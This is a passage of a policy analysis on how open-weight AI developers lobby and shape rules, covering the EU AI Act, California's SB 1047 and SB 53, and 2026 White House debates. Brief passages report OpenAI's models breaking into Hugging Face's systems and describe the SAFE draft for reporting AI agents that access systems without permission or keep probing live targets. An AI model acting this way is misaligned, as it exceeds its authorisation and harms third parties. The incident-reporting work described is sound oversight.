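Witnesses at a congressional hearing submit a written statement and answer questions in public. Testifying takes few resources, but the committee decides whom to invite. In May 2025, for example, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on American competitiveness in AI with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. None of the four companies was mainly an open-weight developer, although OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models three months later.

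Briefings are less formal. A developer might tell an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early results from its own tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. The two sides agree on what would be useful to share, and the exchange may continue for months.

The public may learn of developers' contacts with policymakers only from lobbying disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure for the third quarter of 2026 lists contacts with Congress, the White House and the Commerce and State departments, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The subjects included cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, which had become urgent after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Such disclosures give the topics discussed but not what the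 company told officials or whether they believed it.

Briefings probably favour companies with powerful unreleased models, because officials want to know what is coming and cannot find out any other way. A small lab that has already published its weights has less to offer, since the government can download the model and test it.

### Why developers fight over the word "open"

When a law exempts open-source AI, its definition of "open source" determines which companies are exempt. A company can therefore gain as much from a loose definition as from a new exemption.

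In its submission to NTIA, Meta advised against a strict definition. It described openness as a spectrum and wanted developers to decide separately whether to publish the weights, the training data and other parts of a model. Its own working definition covered models whose weights are available for research and commercial use under a licence with an acceptable use policy, a description that fits Llama. GitHub's narrower definition also required code and freedom to use the components for any purpose. Hugging Face preferred to avoid the term. Its earlier comment to the US standards agency NIST, quoted by Meta, referred to "open science", "open access" and a "gradient of openness".

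Governments don't agree on a definition of "open source" either. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that Singapore's framework for generative AI expects an open-source developer to supply all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. A US bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models but did not define them. If Congress passed such a law, an agency or a court would have to define the term, and companies could again argue for a definition that suits them.

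The table applies four definitions to three models. Qwen here means the versions under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

| Definition | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common industry usage | Open source | Open source | Open source |
| EU AI Act | Not open source | Open source | Open source |
| Open Source Initiative | Not open source | Probably not | Open source |
| Singapore's framework | Not open source | Probably not | Probably open source |

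Llama fails the EU's test because of its licence. Qwen passes that test but would probably fail the last two tests, because Alibaba does not publish everything needed to rebuild the model. If the EU had adopted the Open Source Initiative's definition, Qwen would probably not have been exempt, and Alibaba would have had to write the documentation and appoint a European representative.

Qiu and colleagues used game theory to study how a developer might respond to such a definition. They score openness, ω, from 0 for an unreleased model to 1 for a model with every component public and no limits on use. The regulator sets a threshold, θ, and a developer below it has to pay a compliance cost, p. The developer's total cost is:

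α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p (the last term only if ω < θ)

The first term is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with openness and with the model's initial performance, α₀. The second is the cost of running the model for customers, where c is a cost rate and α₁ is the model's performance after another company fine-tunes it. This cost falls with openness because more users run the model themselves. The compliance cost disappears all at once when the developer reaches the threshold, so the developer may open the model just enough to qualify.

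Suppose a company would choose an openness of 0.5 without regulation, and compliance would cost it $3 million. If the threshold for an exemption is 0.6 and reaching it would cost $2 million in lost sales, the company opens the model a little more and takes the exemption. If the threshold is 0.9 and reaching it would cost $5 million, the company stays at 0.5 and pays for compliance. In this example, the stricter definition leads to a less open model.

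The equation is a set of assumptions, and a single score doesn't distinguish, for example, a restrictive licence from missing training data. But one result does fit how companies behave: the better a model performs before anyone adapts it, the more its developer gains by keeping it closed and selling access. An exemption is therefore least likely to persuade the developers of the most capable models to publish them.

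Companies also help to write voluntary standards that governments might later adopt. Meta worked on guidance for releasing models safely through the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a Meta vice president as vice-chair of its board. Meta then asked NTIA for feedback on the guidance, to make it more likely that NTIA and NIST would include it in their own. Small organisations can take part too, but they have to spare an expert for months of meetings.

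### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Companies can also write rules for themselves, partly in the hope that governments will then see less need to. Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems. The members share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. In October, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, linked the alliance to discussions in Washington about new laws on open and closed models. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), he said Nvidia was trying to "get in front of this conversation".

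NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls on policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions on the most advanced ones. The Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, made much the same request in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

Its members have also contributed working software. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that restricts what an AI agent can see and do, and Shieldstral, a safety classifier that Mistral released with open weights.

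The alliance has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, which the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August. Members would report an incident if an AI system accessed someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. They would also report some near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and records of the agent's actions, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

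Members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Cybersecurity Dive reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

A company would have to report an incident even if it had believed its test environment was simulated. This rule would cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI is not a member of the alliance, and neither are Anthropic, Google and Meta.

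Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance do not yet have to report anything. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites them to contribute tools, collaborate on standards and help shape guidance for regulators, but it lists no duties and presents SAFE as a draft open for comment. Even if the alliance adopted the draft, a company could presumably leave. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a system for learning from incidents, without enforcement. California's law gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents, which is longer than SAFE would, but the state can fine a large developer that doesn't report.

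SAFE also lacks a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will use a report against the company that filed it. Nvidia compares SAFE to NASA's aviation reporting system, but US regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations to that system. Without similar protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to report as little as possible. An Nvidia vice president told Axios there had been "very little pushback" on the proposal, but a company can support a draft without knowing how it would act after an embarrassing incident.

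The proposal does suit open weights in one respect, because it would apply to companies that run agents and supply their tools as well as to model developers. If a bank's agent, built on a downloaded model, broke into another company, the bank would have the records and could report the incident, while the model's developer might never hear of it. Criminals who run downloaded models, however, would not report incidents.

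The White House has also relied on promises. On 29 September, executives from Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreed that their companies would regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae. President Trump described the agreement as morally binding, which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

### Lobbying and election money

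US companies that lobby the federal government report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from news and watchdog accounts of these filings. Anthropic, a closed developer, is included for comparison.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | Nearly 6 | 5.9 |
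| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

The 2025 figures are from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the second-quarter 2026 figures are from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington*. Meta's third-quarter 2026 figure is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and the other two figures for that quarter are from Infobae.

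Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and campaigns for open models, spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second, according to Axios (2025). It spent $1.3 million in the third, for a nine-month total of about $2.7 million.

Small differences between companies' reported lobbying spending mean little, because companies may choose between two legal methods of counting. Infobae reports that Nvidia uses a definition from tax law, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the lobbying law's. Published totals also vary. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the three companies' combined spending in the third quarter of 2026 at about $7.5 million, while their own filings add up to $5.79 million. Nvidia's total for 2025 is $6 million in Infobae's account and $4.9 million in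 *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Both figures are several times the $640,000 that Nvidia spent in 2024.

None of these totals shows how much a company spent on open weights. Meta also lobbies on privacy, content moderation, digital taxes and children's safety online, and Nvidia on chip exports. Andreessen Horowitz's filing for the third quarter of 2025 listed open-source AI alongside digital assets, tax, financial technology and the annual defence bill, without giving an amount for each. In the summer of 2026, Meta's spending hardly changed from the previous quarter, despite fierce debate in Washington over open models. The company may have moved lobbyists from other issues to open models, or its total spending may be a poor measure of its interest in them.

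Some lobbying money pays for people who already know Congress. Tony Samp, who leads AI policy work at the law firm DLA Piper, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, and OpenAI is one of the firm's clients, according to Bloomberg Government. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

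Election spending can be much larger than lobbying spending. US political committees called super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising if they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started with more than $100 million in pledges. That is over 35 times what Andreessen Horowitz spent on lobbying in the first nine months of that year. The network favours one national set of AI rules over separate state laws, a goal that is not specific to open weights. Candidates who want strict limits on releases might still expect the network to advertise against them.

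### What a small lab can do

Meta had 86 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, about one for every six members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). In the following quarter, it spent about $66,000 a day on lobbying. A small lab that hired one policy specialist for $150,000 a year would spend less on that salary than Meta spent in three days. The specialist could respond to a consultation or follow one bill closely, but could not also watch 50 state legislatures and meet the staff of every committee that might amend the bill.

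Small organisations do better where expertise counts for more than staff numbers. The Open Source Initiative sells no models, but it wrote the definition of open-source AI that others have to accept or argue against. EleutherAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on the data-filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, which gave officials evidence about safeguards that lobbying could not have supplied. A small lab can also join a coalition, as EleutherAI, Nous Research and Reflection did with the Open Secure AI Alliance. This gets it a hearing it could not get alone, but it then speaks alongside Nvidia and Microsoft, whose interests only partly overlap with its own.

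### Does engagement inform regulators or capture them?

Regulators need information from developers, who know most about how their models work and what a rule would cost. Relying on them risks regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, believes this is already happening and describes technology companies' access to the Trump administration as "pay-to-play politics". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) that all the money was on the side opposing regulation.

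Steinhauser overstates the case, since POGO itself notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. But the companies that spend heavily have often got what they wanted. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* points out that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI laws, and that in December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to limit them. This doesn't show that lobbying led to the order, because the administration was already hostile to regulation and might have signed it without any lobbying.

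An agency that changed its position after private meetings, without any new facts to justify the change, would be better evidence of regulatory capture. The NTIA consultation doesn't fit that description. The agency heard from both sides in public, and it neither promoted openness unconditionally nor ruled out future limits. Private briefings are harder to judge because outsiders can't see what officials learned from them. Requiring agencies to publish the date, participants and main claims of each meeting would help, though some details of security flaws would have to stay secret.

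An agency that regulates a closed model depends on the developer for access and may become reluctant to offend it. Open weights reduce this risk of regulatory capture because an agency with its own experts can test them without the developer's help, though only after the release.

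## How did open-weight advocates change earlier laws?

Advocates of open models helped win a partial exemption from the EU's AI Act. They also helped rewrite SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, so that developers would not have to shut down model copies they no longer controlled. It is much less clear that they caused Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, because he did not mention open models in his reasons and developers of closed models, such as OpenAI, had opposed it too.

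### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The draft regulated high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and covered an open model only as part of such a system.

In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, widened the scope of the draft EU AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, "including as open source software", and applied many of the duties for high-risk systems to it. The European Parliament's version, agreed in June 2023, exempted open-source components that were not supplied commercially, but did not exempt foundation models.

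Six organisations responded in July 2023 with a joint paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other signatories were Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, the open-dataset publisher LAION and the European think tank Open Future. Open Future (2023) explained in an announcement with the same title that the Parliament's rules on foundation models had prompted the paper. GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that the Act might treat open projects like commercial products.

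The signatories' main objections were practical. The Parliament wanted every developer of a foundation model to run a quality management system, which usually requires a finished product and staff who know the law, and volunteers have neither. It also wanted developers to record the energy used in training, but a project that borrows a public supercomputer cannot measure this itself. Developers would have had to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity that could take on such a duty.

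The coalition accepted that all foundation models on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. It wanted heavier duties to apply only to models that a company deployed commercially or that passed a threshold that a new AI Office would set and review. It also asked for a definition of an AI component, assurance that sharing components in a public repository would not trigger the Act, and permission for researchers to test models in limited real-world conditions, such as public demonstrations.

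The final negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were mostly private. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They preferred codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to focus on applications. Mistral, then only a few months old, had lobbied for much the same approach. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha. The negotiators reached a deal in December.

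| Issue | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Coalition's demand, July 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses the exemption | "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models" | Treat open development of foundation models separately | "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks" |
| Duties on models | The same for all foundation models | Basic duties for all, heavier ones above a threshold or for commercial models | Basic duties for most, heavier ones for models with systemic risk |
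| Public repositories | Sharing components there does not place them on the market | Keep this and make it clearer | Sharing components there does not in itself count as making money from them |
| Real-world testing | Outside the research exemption | Allow limited testing | Still outside the research exemption |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that the final Act denies the exemption only to the largest or most capable open foundation models, whereas the Parliament would have denied it to all of them. The Act also dropped the requirement that developers of general-purpose models have a quality management system. It went further than the coalition had proposed by excusing open models from documentation duties that the coalition had been willing to accept for models on the market. However, the duties on copyright and training data remained.

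The exemption is less useful to a careful developer than it may seem. Hugging Face notes in its *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* that many of the required practices, such as clear documentation, were already common among open-source developers.

France, Germany and Italy did not get their main demand, because the Act imposes binding duties on general-purpose models. But its threshold for systemic risk was far above the computing power Mistral had used to train the models it had published. In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, as a closed model and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that the company had presented itself as a European champion of open source while it was negotiating with a large American company.

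### SB 1047 as introduced

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), on 7 February 2024. The original text applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to others of similar ability. Before training such a model, developers had to decide whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that it would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

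A developer that could not rule this out had to be able to shut the model down until later tests cleared it. The shutdown had to include "all copies and derivative models" on computers controlled by "a person". The bill did not specify that this person was the developer, so someone could read it as requiring a developer to shut down copies on strangers' machines. An April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also required reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using such a model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. Critical harm broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

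An open-weight developer could not shut down other people's copies of its model, and even thorough testing could not rule out everything that someone might add to it.

### The objections and the amendments

In a May letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, several trade associations told the legislature that the bill would require developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might make them liable for uses they could not control. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law and Economics (2024) called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

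The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, made the most specific demands in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It asked for a workable exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, duties limited to cases where developers had control, and exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. The group noted that no open model had yet reached 10²⁶ operations, but it expected that some would.

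Meta itself also objected, warning that the bill would endanger open models that start-ups relied on. Opponents feared that Meta would stop publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. This was plausible, since Meta was probably the open-weight developer closest to the bill's threshold.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), wrote that the bill was well-intended but would harm American innovation. She also worried about university researchers, who depend on open models because they can't afford to train large ones.

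The legislature narrowed the shutdown duty in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the duty as "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and explains that the amendments excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The amendments also removed the exemption that the AI Alliance had wanted to make workable. To qualify for it, developers had to establish that a model was safe before training it, when they could not yet test it.

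In August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would still require developers to be able to shut down an original model even if they didn't control it, because the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. By the time the bill passed later that month, those words applied to the original model as well.

Fine-tuning was harder to deal with, because the legislature had to decide when a modified model became somebody else's responsibility. Under the June text, a person who fine-tuned an existing model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became the developer of a new model, while below that threshold the original developer remained responsible. The committee's staff doubted that this was feasible. A leaked and possibly unreliable estimate put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI had said that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour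 with roughly 200,000. The original developer could therefore be responsible for a model that somebody else had altered using about one 65-millionth as much data as it was first trained on.

In August Wiener added a cost threshold. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a model would have no duties as a developer. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million, so the cost threshold would have made little difference at first. It mattered because, starting in 2027, a state agency could lower the compute threshold but could not change the dollar figure.

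This protected people who adapted models more than it protected the companies that released them. Calvin noted that the original developer would still be liable if its model had materially enabled someone to cause a critical harm. The final definition of a derivative was also badly drafted. Read literally, it excluded models fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would have been nearly all fine-tuned models.

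A week before these amendments, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) had asked Wiener to clarify what the bill meant by "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a critical harm. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak, because a criminal can write a ransom note just as well by hand, and the bill was concerned with models that materially helped someone cause a disaster. But their complaint about the wording was fair, since the bill only said what reasonable assurance was not. The August amendments replaced the term with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and listed factors for judging it.

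The table shows the main demands from the bill's first version to the one the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Issue | February 2024 | Demand | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The model, "including all copies and derivative models" | AI Alliance: only where developers have control | "A covered model controlled by a developer", and derivatives it controls |
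| Costly fine-tuning | Any "modified or unmodified copy" is a derivative, however much someone has changed it | SIIA: no liability for uses the developer cannot control | Someone who uses at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million, becomes the developer |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face: define it | "Reasonable care" |
| Open-source exceptions | None | AI Alliance: add them throughout | None |

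### Did opponents misdescribe the bill?

Wiener and his supporters accused opponents of misleading the public, and some of the opponents' claims were wrong. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Wiener called this "categorically false".

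At the time, the bill did require a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a wilful lie, so an officer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz made the narrower claim that the bill created criminal liability in some cases, which was true until the August amendments removed the perjury provision. The firm also worried that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk, and would protect themselves by listing every danger their lawyers could think of.

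Lovely's *Lies and deception* accused Andreessen Horowitz of making two false claims. The first was that developers would have to prove their models could never be used to cause the listed harms. The bill asked only for reasonable assurance, and stated that this did not mean certainty. The original requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability was demanding, but still much weaker than proof.

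The second concern was that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI. This was reasonable under the February text. But the June amendments classed an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a downloaded copy unless the developer controlled it. By August, the concern therefore depended on a strained reading of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the June definition of a developer excluded people who did only a little fine-tuning.

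Some of the sponsors' reassurances were incomplete too. The committee's staff wrote that open-source users could "rest easy", because the models they downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. But the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, presents safety testing as the condition for an open release. A company that relied on refusals that users could remove might not have met that condition, even if the same safeguards had been adequate for a hosted service. This put open models at a disadvantage, which was the purpose of the bill.

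### The remaining opposition and the veto

Opposition continued after the amendments. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In her letter, published by the committee's Democrats, she argued that nobody would build a product on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time. She also cited NTIA's recommendation the previous month against restricting open weights for the time being, which followed a federal consultation in which Meta and GitHub had taken part.

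In a second letter on 19 August, to the speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. They argued that the standards and tests it depended on were badly underdeveloped. *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter replying to them, pointed out that NIST had released guidance in July on managing the risks of such models.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 but passed the final one by only 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill lost support even as amendments made it easier to comply with, so the campaign against it probably influenced legislators whom the amendments did not win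 over.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill made no distinction based on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

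Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to change the bill.

### How much did the advocates cause?

The advocates most clearly influenced SB 1047's shutdown duty. The AI Alliance asked the legislature to limit the bill to models under a developer's control. The committee's staff cited the open-source community's concern as a reason for changing the definition, and the new wording did what the Alliance had asked. Wiener also said he had made several changes because of concerns about open source, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024).

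Open-source developers supplied a good argument against the shutdown duty, and organisations with more influence in Sacramento repeated it. To explain the objection, the committee's staff quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby, rather than Hugging Face or EleutherAI. The Chamber used nearly the same words as the trade associations' letter in May, so the lobbyists had evidently coordinated.

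The August amendments had more varied causes. Anthropic, a closed developer, had asked for several of the changes in July, including the removal of a proposed new regulator. The permanent $10 million threshold was aimed at people who adapt open models, so open-source groups probably deserve more credit for it. The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face arrived only a week before the amendments, which left little time for it to influence a complicated redraft.

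The veto is the hardest outcome to attribute. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) credited Andreessen Horowitz with a "winning crusade" against the bill. One of the bill's sponsors similarly blamed the power of the technology industry. Both accounts are plausible, but neither shows what persuaded Newsom. His preference for regulating high-risk uses resembles the AI Alliance's request to regulate applications instead of models. But most of the industry wanted the same thing, and open-weight developers would hardly have welcomed his suggestion that small models might need regulation too.

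Newsom also had other reasons to hesitate. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier in September, he told a conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Fear of losing those companies and opposition from prominent members of his own party might well have led him to veto the bill even if it had exempted open models completely.

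In the EU, advocates can claim some credit for the exemption, but the idea predated their joint paper. The Parliament's text had already exempted other open-source components, and the paper's signatories called parts of it helpful. EU lawmakers were also used to treating open source separately. The signatories cited a 2019 copyright law that exempted platforms for developing open-source software from some duties, and similar exemptions that the Commission had proposed in its bills on product liability and cybersecurity.

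The paper's clearest success was the two-level system, with heavier duties only above a threshold. The Commission and Spain, which chaired the Council's negotiations, also promoted a similar system in autumn 2023. Meanwhile, three large governments, including France and Germany, were threatening to block binding rules altogether, which gave the Parliament a strong reason to accept lighter ones. The coalition had shown how such rules might work, but unlike those governments, it had no vote in the Council. Without minutes of the final negotiations, outsiders cannot tell how much each party contributed.

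### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on future legislation and made Li one of its leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended rules based mainly on transparency. Wiener drew on its report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, and by helping to design its replacement she probably influenced the law more than any of the letters did.

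SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its whistleblower protections and its plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had praised while criticising SB 1047. It dropped most of the duties that would have affected the decision to publish weights.

| Duty | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Every covered developer | Large developers only |
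| Release | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | For models the developer controls | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million |

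The difference in penalties is large. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $420 million on computing to train a model could have owed up to $42 million, but only for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Open-weight developers and their investors reacted more calmly to SB 53. Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Andreessen Horowitz gave it some credit for considering start-ups' needs, but objected that California was regulating how companies develop AI and might entrench the largest ones. The firm wanted Congress to set a single national standard and was already helping to fund Leading the Future's campaign for one.

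## What happened when Washington considered limits in 2026?

In July 2026 the Trump administration discussed sanctions and bans against Chinese open-weight models, but imposed none that summer. On 4 August it told AI companies that its new programme for testing models before release would exclude open-weight models. A campaign by start-ups and large technology companies probably helped to prevent quick action against Chinese models. There is less reason to credit it with protecting American models, because few officials seem to have wanted to restrict them. The White House's autumn measures put no binding duties on open-weight developers, but Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may try to impose some.

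### The June order

Officials had considered restricting Chinese models before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory discouraging companies from using the models. The White House considered letting US companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four.

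President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt mainly with a different worry, that the most advanced models had become very good at hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing programme. The NSA would use a classified benchmark of cyber skills to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help to select.

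The order does not mention open weights. Its definition depends on cyber skills, so an open model could have met it. But the procedure suits a company that releases a model in stages, first to the government, then to a few partners and later to everyone. A developer that intended to post its weights publicly would have had to add those stages to its plans.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for the "publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Open-weight developers therefore had some protection well before they began to campaign. WIRED reports that David Sacks, a technology investor, got some of the order's regulatory provisions weakened at the last minute. Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but could still contact the president directly.

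### Talk of bans in July

On 14 July a senior White House official left open the possibility of further action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Some open-weight developers wanted government action other than restrictions on them. The American start-up Reflection had recently pitched the administration a framework for open-source models.

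Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few days later. On 17 July, Sacks pointed out that it was the first Chinese model to reach the top of Frontend Code Arena, an evaluation platform. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that he used the result to argue that the United States could lose its lead unless it regulated lightly. Two days later, he accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

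Other officials thought Kimi K3 was a reason to restrict Chinese models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation in which five people said officials were discussing options including sanctions, a blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

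An Entity List designation mainly restricts what others may supply to the listed company, so it might not have stopped Americans from downloading its models from a public site. The effect of a cloud ban would have depended on whether hosting freely available weights counts as doing business with their developer. Legal uncertainty alone might still have led large companies to stop using the models. One of Axios' sources expected procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure to drive American companies away from Chinese models more gradually than a ban would.

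Officials disagreed, mostly over Chinese models, and one told WIRED that it was "an argument with ten sides". Bessent was the most aggressive towards Chinese labs. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took a hard line and concentrated on distillation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a middle position and had considered incentives for leading American labs to make open-weight models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, usually had the final say. Despite his threats, Bessent had told her that the United States and its allies needed to develop their own open-weight models faster.

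A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the New York Times, since sanctions against a few companies would not be a blanket ban.

### The letters of 22 and 24 July

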